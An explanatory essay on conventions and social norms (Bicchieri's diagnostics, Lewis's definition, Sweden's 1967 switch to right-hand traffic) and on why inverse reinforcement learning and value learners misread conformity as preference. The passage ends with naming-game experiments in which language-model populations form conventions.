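# Conventions, Descriptive Norms and Social Norms: What Shared Behavior Reveals About Preferences

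## Why a whole group may act alike, and why the reason matters to an observer

A regularity is a pattern of behavior that most members of a group show in a recurring kind of situation. For example, someone who watches a cafeteria for a week may see nearly every diner carry their tray to a rack by the door after eating.

Several explanations fit that week of watching. Perhaps each diner dislikes a cluttered table and would clear it even in an empty room. A newcomer may have no view about trays and copy the others, assuming they know how the place works. If the line to the rack always runs clockwise, people keep to that direction because walking against it means a collision. Some diners would happily leave the tray where it is but expect a look from the next table. A few think it wrong to leave their mess to the cleaning staff, whatever others do. The trays reach the rack in every case, but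 the explanations differ in what would have to change before people acted differently.

That difference matters to anyone who wants to end a practice or spread one. It also matters to designers of value learners, AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. These designers need to know whether a week of returned trays is evidence of what the diners like or of how they adjust to one another.

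### Preferences and expectations

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these explanations comes from Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, a paper on experimental method, calls her account the currently dominant theoretical framework for social norms.

*Preference* here means a disposition to choose in a specific way, all things considered, which is how Bicchieri (2016) defines it in a set of teaching slides. She adds that preferences are not likings. A diner who returns the tray only to avoid a scowl therefore prefers to return it. In this sense, everyone in the room prefers to return their trays, so an observer learns very little from that about why they do it. A *private preference* is what a person would choose if the behavior and opinions of others had no influence on the choice. The diner who fears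 the scowl has a private preference for leaving the tray on the table.

An *unconditional preference* does not depend on what others do or expect. In Bicchieri's example, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and each would do so whatever the neighbors wore. A *conditional preference* is a preference for doing something only if one holds certain beliefs about what others do or expect. A trader on an exchange floor uses a particular hand signal only as long as she believes that the other traders use it too. The choice an observer sees matches what the person privately prefers when the preference is unconditional, but can differ from it when the preference is conditional.

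The beliefs in question need sorting as well. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, ask of each belief whether it is about other people and whether it is about what ought to be done. "Most people here return their trays" is an *empirical expectation*, a belief about what others in fact do. "People here think I should return mine" is a *normative expectation*, a belief about what others think one ought to do. "I should return mine" is a *personal normative belief*, a person's own view of what ought to be done. (The remaining combination is an ordinary factual belief, such as that dirty trays attract flies.)

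People easily confuse the last two kinds of "should", and attitude researchers long did too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites Warner and DeFleur's 1969 study of racial discrimination. In that study, people's beliefs about what society says one should do, rather than what they personally thought, best accounted for discriminatory behavior.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one for each person, in which no one can do better by changing only their own action. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together. Golf together is worth 2 to the first friend and 1 to the second, opera together is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second, and an afternoon apart is worth 0 to both. Playing golf together is an equilibrium because the friend who prefers opera gets 1 by joining the golfer and 0 by going to the opera alone. Going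 to the opera together is an equilibrium for the same reason. An observer who sees the pair on the golf course every week therefore cannot tell which of them would rather be at the opera.

### Five kinds of regularity

Bicchieri classifies regularities by the beliefs and preferences that keep them going.

| Kind | What sustains it | What would make people stop |
|---|---|---|
| Custom or shared habit | Each person's own needs or tastes; no expectations about others | The reason lapses, or a better option turns up |
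| Descriptive norm | Empirical expectations | People come to believe that others have stopped |
| Convention | Empirical expectations, where everyone does better by matching | People come to believe that others have switched to another solution |
| Social norm | Empirical and normative expectations together | People no longer believe that others comply, or no longer believe that others think they should |
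| Moral norm | Personal normative belief; no expectations about others | A change of conviction |

In this scheme, conventions are a subset of descriptive norms in which everyone involved wants to match the others. (The philosopher David Lewis, who first defined conventions as solutions to coordination problems, defined them differently.) *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's 2006 book, gives the miniskirt as an example of a descriptive norm that is not a convention. Most women who took it up in the 1960s wanted to match the trendsetters, but the trendsetters did not care whether anybody matched them. In the chapter's model, the follower already owns long skirts and trousers and would do better if those were in fashion, but she buys the miniskirt because above all she wants to be fashionable. Sales figures would suggest widespread enthusiasm for short skirts.

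Social norms need normative expectations as well as empirical ones because they usually require people to act against their self-interest. When interests align and people only have to coordinate, as with which side of the road to drive on, expecting others to comply may be enough. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that when a rule runs against self-interest, the same expectation gives people an incentive to free ride. For example, if everyone else returns their tray, the room stays tidy and one abandoned tray is hardly noticeable.

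"Custom" has a broad and a narrow sense. A review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a broad definition of custom as the result of "independently motivated actions that happen to be similar". In the 2014 paper, Bicchieri and colleagues had divided such practices into two kinds. They called a practice a rational response if each person calculates his or her own interest, and used "custom" only for what people do because they learned to do it, perhaps long after anyone remembers why. New incentives would end a rational response. People may drop a custom in the narrow sense once they realize that its original reason has gone.

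In the paper's example, child marriage, the way to change the practice depends on why parents follow it. The paper lists twelve explanations from earlier research, including dowries that rise with the bride's age, fear for a daughter's chastity, and the belief that all the other girls are marrying young. If parents are simply calculating costs, a program can change those costs. If they are following a social norm, a family will not change its behavior alone, so the people whose conduct and opinions matter to it, its "reference network", have to change together.

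Real practices don't fit neatly into the table. A dress-down Friday is an optional fashion in one office, while a Los Angeles gang may punish members who break its dress code. The review also describes work by Henderson and Graham on handwashing, which some people do for their own health and others do at least partly because of what they expect of those around them. For a mixed practice like handwashing, it makes more sense to ask how much of the behavior each motive explains than to choose a single label.

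Not everyone accepts the scheme. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offer a rival account, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a norm exists when a significant share of a group holds the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant share knows this. A rule that nearly everyone privately rejects would seem to fail that test, but it can still count as a norm under Bicchieri's account, which looks at what people believe about one another.

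### The diagnostic questions

*Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, describes how to determine first whether a collective behavior is a norm or merely a shared custom and then, if it is a norm, which kind it is. Applied to one diner and one tray, this procedure involves three questions.

1. Would she still return it if she believed that the others did not, and did not think she should? If so, her preference is unconditional, and the behavior is a habit or a matter of conviction.
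2. If not, would it be enough for her to believe that the others return theirs, even if nobody thought that anyone ought to? If so, she is following a descriptive norm, and possibly a convention.
3. If that is not enough, would she return it once she also believed that the others think she should? If so, she is following a social norm.

Each question is a counterfactual about what the diner would do if she held beliefs she does not hold now, and those beliefs never arise in a cafeteria where everyone returns their tray. An observer who watched for a second week would see more trays returned but learn nothing new about the answers. Bicchieri and colleagues state that merely observing a practice does not reveal its nature, because it does not reveal why people go along with it.

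Norms can also shape behavior without visible compliance. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who went out of their way to avoid owing one another favors. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would later have to repay. An observer who saw only the repairs could mistake this avoidance of obligation for a preference for working at night.

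Asking people why they act as they do is better than only watching them, but they may not know the answer. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually honest man whether he would still tell the truth if people systematically lied. He has probably never considered the question, and may realize only on reflection that his honesty depends on other people's.

Surveys can also fail to show why people follow a practice. For child marriage, Bicchieri and colleagues propose asking fathers when their own daughters married, what a father gains or loses by an early marriage, and whether early marriage is good. They would also ask how many of 100 young wives in the community married before 18, and how many of 100 older men approve of such marriages. The answers show which motives are present, but a father may have all of them at once, and the survey does not show which one he acts on. He may also adjust his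 answers to what the interviewer or the village wants to hear.

One way to test whether expectations drive choices is to change the expectations and see whether the choices follow. Nobody can do that with real marriages, so the proposed method uses short stories. A Mr. Badji receives a good marriage offer for his daughter, who is 15 and still at school. In one version most girls in the village marry before 16, and in another most marry after finishing school. Further versions vary what the villagers say a good father does. If respondents' predictions about Mr. Badji shift with what the other girls do, that points to empirical expectations. If they shift with what the villagers say, that points to normative ones. The method assumes that people put themselves in Mr. Badji's place when they answer. This is plausible, but the answers are evidence about imagined choices, not real ones.

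### Inferring rewards from one person at a time

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its observed actions, given an assumption about how it chooses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside an older, related method from econometrics. The data record the situation a person was in (the state) and what the person then did (the action). The usual choice rule is the "softmax", under which people pick better options more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/σ), where *Q* is the action's value, including later consequences, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. An algorithm then looks for a reward function under which this rule would have produced the recorded behavior. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million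 Google Maps trips to estimate what travelers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

With only two options, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value divided by σ. Suppose a diner returns the tray after 95 meals out of 100. The odds are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.9. If σ is 1 and we ignore later consequences, returning the tray is worth about 2.9 more to this diner than leaving it.

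Now suppose there are two such diners. Ana likes a clear table, and returning the tray is worth 2.9 to her no matter who else is there, if anyone. Ben finds the walk a nuisance, which he values at −1, but fitting in is worth 3.9 to him in a room where he expects people to return their trays and to mind if he does not, so his total is also 2.9. Both return the tray 95% of the time, and a system whose states record only the table, the tray and the rack will assign them the same reward. Then both start eating in a place where nobody returns trays and nobody cares. The system predicts 95% for both, which is right for Ana, but Ben now returns his tray about 27% of the time.

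The error arises because the standard model has a single decision-maker and treats other people's actions as part of how the environment responds. Rawat and Rust note this for chess, where the probability of the next position depends on the opponent's move. In the cafeteria, the other diners are part of Ben's environment, like the rack. Since their behavior never changes, the algorithm attributes whatever Ben gains by fitting in to returning the tray itself, and so infers that he likes returning trays.

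Observing more meals would only make the estimate of 2.9 more precise. This is a familiar problem of identification, the question of whether even unlimited data of the kind available could single out one explanation. Rawat and Rust show that many reward functions fit the same behavior perfectly but give different predictions once the environment changes. One remedy they discuss is to observe the same agent in more than one environment. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

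A few lunches in the untidy cafeteria would largely answer the first diagnostic question about Ben, provided the rack there is no farther away and the model tracks what the other diners do. They would not separate the second question from the third, because people in that cafeteria neither return trays nor think that one should, so both of Ben's expectations would disappear at once.

*The Rules We Live By* argues that motives matter because people with different motives respond differently when their expectations change. This answers an objection an economist might raise, that if preferences are whatever choices reveal, Ben prefers to return his tray and his motive adds nothing. The economist's view is good enough for a system that only ever deals with Ben in the first cafeteria, but it fails for one that applies its estimate of his preferences to his lunches at home. An assistant could also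 make the opposite mistake and ignore Ben's wish to fit in. If it left his tray on the table in a full cafeteria because he privately dislikes the walk, it would not be helping him.

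## Driving on the right: convention as Lewis defined it

Driving on the right is an easier case than the cafeteria, where several motives can be at work at once. Almost every driver in the United States keeps to the right, few have any feelings about it, and the reason for doing it is obvious to anyone who imagines driving on the left. It is also the standard example of a convention as David Lewis defined the word in his 1969 book *Convention*.

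Lewis wanted to explain how people come to share a convention they never agreed on. Language was the clearest example of the problem, since people without a language could not have discussed which one to adopt. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had sketched an answer with the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to. Lewis developed the idea using game theory, starting from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination problems. These are situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way.

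### The definition, clause by clause

Lewis's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full, applies to a regularity in behavior among people who repeatedly face the same kind of situation. American drivers, for example, repeatedly meet cars coming the other way. Keeping right is a convention among them if five conditions hold and are common knowledge.

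1. Everyone conforms. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions, so one drunk driver on the wrong side does not abolish the convention.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver rounding a blind bend stakes her life on this.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Drivers all rank "everyone on the right" and "everyone on the left" far above any mixture of the two.
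4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do. If a single driver is still undecided, all the others want that driver to keep right, and so does the driver in question.
5. Some other regularity would have served. If all but one kept left, everyone would want the last driver to keep left too. The two regularities must exclude each other, as these do, since nobody can drive on both sides at once.

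Lewis requires a convention to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, each driver might keep right because she expects the others to, but believe that the others do so from a reflex that no change in traffic could alter. Traffic would look the same, but each driver would be wrong about why the others keep right. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have both argued against the requirement. It seems harmless for driving, because license exams and painted lines are public.

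The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention* (Amadae, 2011) gives units of measurement, languages and inheritance rules as further examples. Each could have been different and still served its purpose.

### Why nobody changes sides alone

A driver gets a payoff of *a* if both cars keep right, *b* if both keep left, and 0 if they keep to different sides.

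| | The other driver keeps right | The other driver keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping right | *a* | 0 |
| Keeping left | 0 | *b* |

If *a* is positive, both cars keeping right is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who swerved alone would lose *a*. Lewis also requires a *coordination equilibrium*, in which nobody would gain if any one person, oneself or another, acted differently. Suppose two drivers reach the last parking space a few seconds apart, and the first takes it while the second drives on. This is a Nash equilibrium because the first driver would lose the space by acting differently, and the second would end up with a fight and a dented fender. It is not a coordination equilibrium, because the second driver would be glad if the first changed course. On the road, each driver has as much reason to want the other to keep right as to do it herself.

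Expectations then keep the pattern going. A driver who believes that a share *p* of oncoming cars keep right can expect *p* × *a* from keeping right and (1 − *p*) × *b* from keeping left, so keeping right is better when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is one half if the two sides are equally good and two thirds if left is twice as good. On an American road *p* is very nearly 1, so she keeps right in either case, which gives the next driver one more reason to expect others to keep right.

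A worse pattern can therefore outlast a better one. In Rousseau's stag hunt, the usual example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and it is worth 2 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, worth 1, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0. If both hunt hare, neither will switch alone, because that would mean going from 1 to 0. Both would rather share a stag, so an observer who inferred from their choices that they prefer hare would be wrong. Hunting stag is worth more on average if the other hunter is more than 50% likely to join, so their choices imply that each thinks the chance is no better than that.

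The philosopher Seumas Miller has pointed out that hare hunting is not quite a convention by Lewis's definition. Clause 4 requires each hunter to prefer that the other hunt hare too, but a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other does. Stag hunting then fails clause 5, because it has no conventional alternative. Miller thinks stag hunting plainly could be a convention, and would drop the requirement for an alternative. Driving is a clearer example of a bad pattern that lasts. If *b* is twice as large as *a*, keeping right meets all of Lewis's conditions, even though everyone would be better off keeping left.

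### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967. Norway and Finland drove on the right, and more than 90% of Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, as is usual in cars built for right-hand traffic.

A government committee had looked into a change as early as 1939. A later inquiry, Statens offentliga utredningar's *Högertrafik* (1954), reports that the committee found no decisive advantage for either side of the road, in theory or in engineering. A Swede sitting on the left of the car could judge the distance to the ditch more easily when squeezing past another car on a narrow road, but saw oncoming traffic later when overtaking. The committee held that the main reason for a change had to be uniformity with other countries' traffic, and that the country had to weigh this against the expense and a dangerous period of transition. This is strong evidence that clause 5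 holds, because experts with every reason to look for a difference between *a* and *b* found little except what the neighboring countries did.

In October 1955 the Swedish government held an advisory referendum on whether to switch to driving on the right. Turnout was 53%. About 83% of those who voted wanted to stay on the left, and 15.5% wanted to change. Parliament kept traffic on the left. In February 1963, according to the consultancy Trivector Traffic (2019), the Nordic Council urged Sweden to change as soon as possible, and in May parliament agreed by a large majority.

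Sweden switched to driving on the right on Sunday, September 3, 1967. The authorities kept nearly all traffic off the roads from one in the morning. Vehicles still out stopped at 4:50, crossed carefully to the other side, and waited there until 5:00. Practically every driver in the country had kept left on Saturday morning and was keeping right by Sunday evening.

Expectations, unlike tastes, can reverse overnight. The state had spent four years on public education, with a campaign logo on milk cartons and underwear, so drivers knew what the others would do at five o'clock and that the others had heard the same message. A system that had fitted a reward for "keeping left" to every Swedish journey up to that Saturday would have predicted that drivers would still keep left on Sunday.

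Sweden's law changed at the same moment as drivers' expectations, so we cannot tell from the switch whether drivers moved to the right for fear of a collision or fear of a fine. The switch does rule out any strong unconditional preference for the left. The direction of the change was not special, since Okinawa moved from the right to the left in 1978. Swedish trains still run on the left. The 1939 committee saw no need to move them because rail traffic was not connected closely enough with road traffic for the choice of side to matter.

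### What the referendum measured

In the 1955 vote, 83% preferred to keep driving on the left rather than switch to the right, so the result may reflect objections to switching as well as a preference for the left. Trivector Traffic reports that some voters feared more accidents. Hagerty's *Dagen H*, a motoring history of the switch, attributes the opposition to the cost of signs and roadworks and to ordinary resistance to change.

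Suppose a year of right-hand traffic is worth *a*, a year of left-hand traffic is worth *b*, and switching from left to right causes a one-time loss of *c*. A voter who looks *T* years ahead should vote for the change if *T* × (*a* − *b*) is greater than *c*. If the right is better by 1 a year and the loss is 5, a voter who looks three years ahead votes no and one who looks ten years ahead votes yes, although both think the right is better. A "no" vote therefore shows only that *a* − *b* is less than *c*/*T*. Habit belongs mostly in *c*, because the discomfort of driving on an unfamiliar side wears off.

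The vote still has one advantage over any amount of traffic data, because voters compared everyone driving on the left with everyone driving on the right. A driver only picks a side for one car, with everyone else's side already settled.

After the switch, Popular Science reports, 57% of Swedes viewed it favorably. The poll and the referendum asked different questions, and by 1967 the money was spent, so *c* no longer counted against driving on the right and may even have counted against going back. The poll therefore doesn't show that forty-odd percent of the country had come to prefer the right in itself. The feared accidents had not happened either. Sweden recorded 1,077 road deaths in 1967, against 1,313 in 1965. Part of that improvement came from lower speed limits, and part probably from more cautious driving. By 1969 accident rates were back to what they had been, so the improvement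 in the autumn of 1967 was not evidence that the right was the safer side.

### What right-hand driving reveals about payoffs

An observer who sees only American traffic can infer that *a* is greater than 0, leaving aside exact indifference, because everyone keeps right and nobody would gain by switching to the left alone. The observer can infer nothing about *b*, because nobody ever receives it. It could equal *a*, be twice as large, or be negative if Americans would for some reason hate driving on the left even when everyone did it. If *b* were negative, there would be no workable alternative, and keeping right would not be a convention. The observer therefore can't tell from the American data whether keeping right is a convention. The Swedish data are enough to establish one, because they contain a stable period on each side and so imply that both *a* and *b* are positive, but they don't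 show which is larger.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning fails here as it did with Ben's trays. Because the other drivers always keep right, keeping right earns *a* and keeping left earns 0, and the method records these as the values of the two lanes. In Britain, the system would steer into oncoming traffic because it had inferred that people prefer the right lane.

If this learner's description of the world included the distance to oncoming cars, it might infer that drivers dislike collisions, which is also true in Britain. But American traffic would give it little help in choosing between that explanation and a preference for the right side. When a car is coming, keeping right and keeping clear of other cars require the same behavior. When the road is empty, people still keep right, which if anything supports the wrong explanation. To choose correctly, the learner would rely mostly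 on the designer's prior knowledge of what roads are for.

Artificial agents that learn to cooperate run into this failure with each other. *Zero-shot coordination* is the task of working with a partner one has never trained with, and conventions are what breaks there. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), which takes its notion of convention from Lewis, observes that the resulting drop in score proves that a convention existed without telling anyone what it was. Its remedy is to calculate how often plays would fail if partners took each action only at its literal meaning, and to look for the situations where they do better. That works in a game whose rules fix what an action literally conveys. (Conventions that language models form in the laboratory are the subject of the next section.)

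Researchers who infer payoffs from games have largely given up on finding a single answer in cases like this. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through the stag hunt. Suppose an observer sees both players hunt stag. Each must then do at least as well with stag as with hare, given that the other hunts stag. This gives one inequality per player and leaves every other payoff unconstrained, so very different payoff tables fit the observed behavior perfectly. In one, stag is the best choice whatever the other player does, so there is no coordination problem. In another, both players get −10 if both hunt hare, which makes one player hunting stag and the other hare an equilibrium as well.

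Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that a game in which every outcome has a payoff of zero is compatible with any equilibrium, which makes it an even less informative explanation. They therefore estimate the *feasible payoff set*, meaning all the payoffs under which the observed play would be an equilibrium. Users can then narrow the set with other knowledge, such as that the game is symmetric. For American traffic, the set would contain every pair in which *a* is at least 0, whatever the value of *b*. This accurately reflects what the observed play reveals about payoffs, but it would not help anyone decide whether a country should switch sides.

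Even the set of payoffs consistent with the observed behavior can be hard to estimate. Suppose a driver is in exact equilibrium and so never picks a worse option. If he never keeps left, the payoff from keeping right must be at least as high as the payoff from keeping left. If he keeps left once in a million trips, the two payoffs must be equal. No sample of ordinary size can distinguish these two cases, yet the corresponding sets of payoffs are far apart. Barbara and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if one assumes that players may fall slightly short of their best option, but that the data required grow as this allowance shrinks. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) deals with noisy players, and its method returns a confidence set of payoffs instead of one estimate when play leaves too many actions unexplored.

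### What would narrow the set

Noise helps somewhat, because people err less often when the outcome matters more to them. Under the softmax rule from the previous section, the log-odds of keeping right are (*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*)/σ. When *p* is 1, the second term vanishes, so an observer who knows σ can work out *a* but learns nothing about *b*. To learn about *b*, the observer has to see what people do when others behave differently.

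In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, one player hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, so each faces a slightly different partner. They assume symmetric payoffs and known noise levels, which makes this variation just enough to recover the correct payoff differences. Stag beats hare by about 3 against a stag hunter, and hare beats stag by about 1 against a hare hunter. The four payoffs themselves remain unknown.

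One can also create the variation deliberately. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who patrol a reserve and the poachers who try to avoid them. They prove that in some games, if the leader watches responses to only one fixed policy, no method can bring the loss from a badly chosen plan below a certain level with a probability above one half, however long the leader watches. If the leader keeps changing the policy so as to learn the most from each response, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. In a simulated poaching game, this method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives. A highway agency cannot experiment this way, because it would have to send some cars down the left side of the road to see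 how other drivers respond.

Variation that arises on its own may be too small to use. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) distinguishes payoffs that the data identify from payoffs that the data measure. Three rival policies of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may be enough to identify a payoff in principle but useless in practice. In the simplest case, a tenth of the variation in what others do requires about a hundred times as much data.

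Driving shows how bad this can get. Suppose σ is 1 and *a* is 3. These values are convenient, though they describe an unrealistically careless driver. We want to know whether *b* is 3 or 6.

| Share of others keeping right | Keeps right if *b* = 3 | Keeps right if *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% |

When everyone drives on the right, the two hypotheses make the same prediction. If one car in a hundred drove on the left, it would take something like 90,000 observed choices to tell them apart, compared with a few dozen if traffic were evenly split. Liu and Lin face the same problem with U.S. airline data. On the routes where American and Southwest both appear, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so the records contain little evidence of what American would do without it. Even for the best-measured payoff that depends on the rival,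 the range of uncertainty was about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behavior.

Some conventions come with better variation. Physicists who work on relativity must choose between two sign conventions for measuring distance in spacetime, known as metric signatures. Individuals have their own preferences, but the coauthors of a paper have to settle on one. Since people write with different partners, an observer can see the same person under different pressures, which the road hardly ever allows. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (2025) finds that the last author's preference tends to win. A physicist's joint papers may therefore say more about the seniority of the coauthors than about the physicist's own taste. (Separating taste from conformity in large groups comes up again with household energy use.)

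### Whether conventions carry an "ought"

Lewis's drivers keep right because it suits them, given what the others do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this account leaves out something essential, which is that people *ought* to follow a convention. In her view, if there is a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, guests ought to send one, and this can remain true in a circle where hardly anyone still does. Under Lewis's first clause, such a circle would not have the convention at all.

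Lewis anticipated part of this when he argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention is in place, each person can see that conforming serves her own preferences and that the others expect and want her to conform. Lewis held that, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and those of others, so she ought to conform. If she does not, the others will see her acting against everyone's preferences, including her own, and will tend to respond with reproach or distrust.

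Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough. We can imagine rational people who follow one of Lewis's conventions but never think of it as binding and never scold anyone for breaking it. If the "ought" is part of what a convention is, that should be impossible. Amadae objects that Lewis's argument reduces obligation to the satisfaction of preferences. Someone who counts correctly follows a shared standard of correctness, whether or not a right answer brings a reward.

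Francesco Guala, a philosopher who also runs economic experiments, treated this as an empirical question. He and Luigi Mittone had groups repeatedly play a coordination game, then gave some players a financial reason to break the established pattern. Guala takes the results as evidence that a history of coordination gives a pattern some normative force of its own, which Lewis's theory misses. Experiments cannot settle whether this "ought" belongs to the definition of convention, as Gilbert holds. But if conventions do gain normative force with use, then the *a* that an observer estimates from an old convention combines the benefit of matching others with the wish to avoid their disapproval. The benefit of matching is surely the much stronger motive on a busy road, though avoiding disapproval may be the much stronger one for thank-you notes.

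### Unknown alternatives, property and degrees of arbitrariness

Tyler Burge objects that Lewis requires people to know too much about their own conventions. He imagines an isolated society with one language, whose religion teaches that no other language is possible. Lewis requires common knowledge that an alternative would have served, and these people would deny it. Burge still regards their language as conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another that served them equally well with about the same effort. This seems right, and it makes regularities harder to sort by interview. Burge's villagers might say they would go on speaking this way even if everyone else changed, or they might not understand the question. Their answers would suggest an unconditional preference, even though they are following a convention that none of them has ever seen broken.

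Robert Sugden denies that a convention has to solve a coordination problem. His example is property, which works like the parking space. Two people want something worth 2. If they share it, each gets 1. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, say each ends up with −1. Now let everyone adopt the rule "fight if you already have it, yield if you don't". No one can do better by breaking the rule alone, so it sustains itself, as the opposite rule would. (The encyclopedia's table gives each fighter ½ instead of −1, but then the newcomer would do better to fight too, and the rule would collapse.) Yet, unlike a driver, nobody here wants everyone to conform. Each person would like the others to yield every time, so Lewis's fourth clause fails.

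Sugden's case is more likely than the road to mislead a value learner. People walk past thousands of bicycles a day without taking one, and a system that inferred rewards from their behavior would conclude that they don't want a bicycle. An observer on the highway at least sees people getting something they want, a safe arrival, whereas the people who leave the bicycles alone get nothing. They keep yielding because of what they expect the owner to do.

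Cailin O'Connor questions the sharp line between conventional and non-conventional patterns. On her view, almost everything is at least a little conventional. Lewis also allowed for degrees, but he meant the extent to which a population satisfies the clauses of his definition. O'Connor means how arbitrary a solution is, which she measures by how likely each possible solution was to emerge. The side of the road a country drives on is highly arbitrary if both sides were equally likely to be adopted, while a solution that would have emerged in 99 histories out of 100 is only slightly arbitrary.

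O'Connor's scale also bears on how much a pattern can reveal about what people want. When nearly every history leads to the same solution, something about people or their surroundings must favor it, and that may well be a preference. But a pattern is mostly due to accident if the outcome could have gone either way. An observer can look for the difference by comparing communities that settled the matter separately. Countries have ended up on both sides of the road, for example, and drivers in Britain show no sign of wishing they drove on the right.

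## Language models that settle on a shared name: a convention made in the laboratory

Researchers can rerun the formation of a small convention in a laboratory to see whether a different one might have won, which nobody can do with a country's choice of which side of the road to drive on. They usually use the *naming game*, in which players meet in random pairs and try to give the same thing the same name. In recent years they have also run it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A researcher can erase a model's record of the game and ask for its first choice thousands of times, which measures each player's own leaning far more directly than any experiment with people could.

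### A name for a face

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and assigned them to groups of 24, 48 or 96.

1. The software matched each player at random with someone from the group.
2. Both players looked at a photograph of a face and typed a name for it, without seeing what the other was typing.
3. If the names matched, each player gained 50 cents. If not, each lost 25 cents.
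4. The players saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners.

The face stayed the same throughout. Players did not know how many others there were or what anyone except their own partners had chosen, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

In the groups of 24, more than 60% of the players were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were by round 22. A group of 96 took about as long. But when each player could meet only four others, neighbors quickly agreed on a name. Agreeing earned them money, so they had little reason to change, and after 25 rounds different groups of neighbors were still using different names.

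The winning names were probably not just the ones that were already popular. Every group tried more names than it had members, and the results looked the same when players chose from a list of ten names, shuffled for each person. In a survey afterward, every respondent from the fully mixed groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people used it. They knew enough to choose the same name as their next partner, but they lacked the common knowledge that Lewis requires for a convention.

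### How many people it takes to change the name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested what holds a shared name in place. They let ten groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then added confederates who always used the same alternative, whatever their partners did. In five groups, confederates made up 21% or less of the total, and on average 6% of the other players were using the alternative at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25 to 31%, and at least 72% of the other players switched. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most players switched only in the group with the extra one.

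A quarter can be enough, even though three partners out of four still use the old name, because players have short memories and sometimes meet several users of the new name by chance. Suppose a player remembers 12 rounds and uses whichever name was more common in them. If 15% of partners use the new name, it will fill more than half of that memory about 0.07% of the time. If 25% do, this will happen about 1.4% of the time, or some twenty times as often. Each player who switches, even briefly, makes the new name more common for everyone else, and past a certain point these switches lead to enough others to keep the change going.

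The players' preference for the old name therefore depended on what their partners did. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% tipping point to hold everywhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, who predicted the tipping point from measurable features of the population.

### The same game with language models

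Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each copy, or agent, received a text that described a game between two players, listed the available letters in random order, and gave the scoring as 100 points for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch. The text also included the agent's last five rounds but did not mention a group.

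The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, mostly in groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from. Every model's groups converged on a single letter. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer than the others, which converged by about round 15. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also converged.

When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, A won because they strongly favored it from the start. To remove such a preference, the researchers offered only Q and M, and checked which one agents chose with an empty record. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference, but the groups still mostly chose M.

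| Model | M chosen with an empty record | Groups that settled on M | Committed share needed to overturn M | Committed share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

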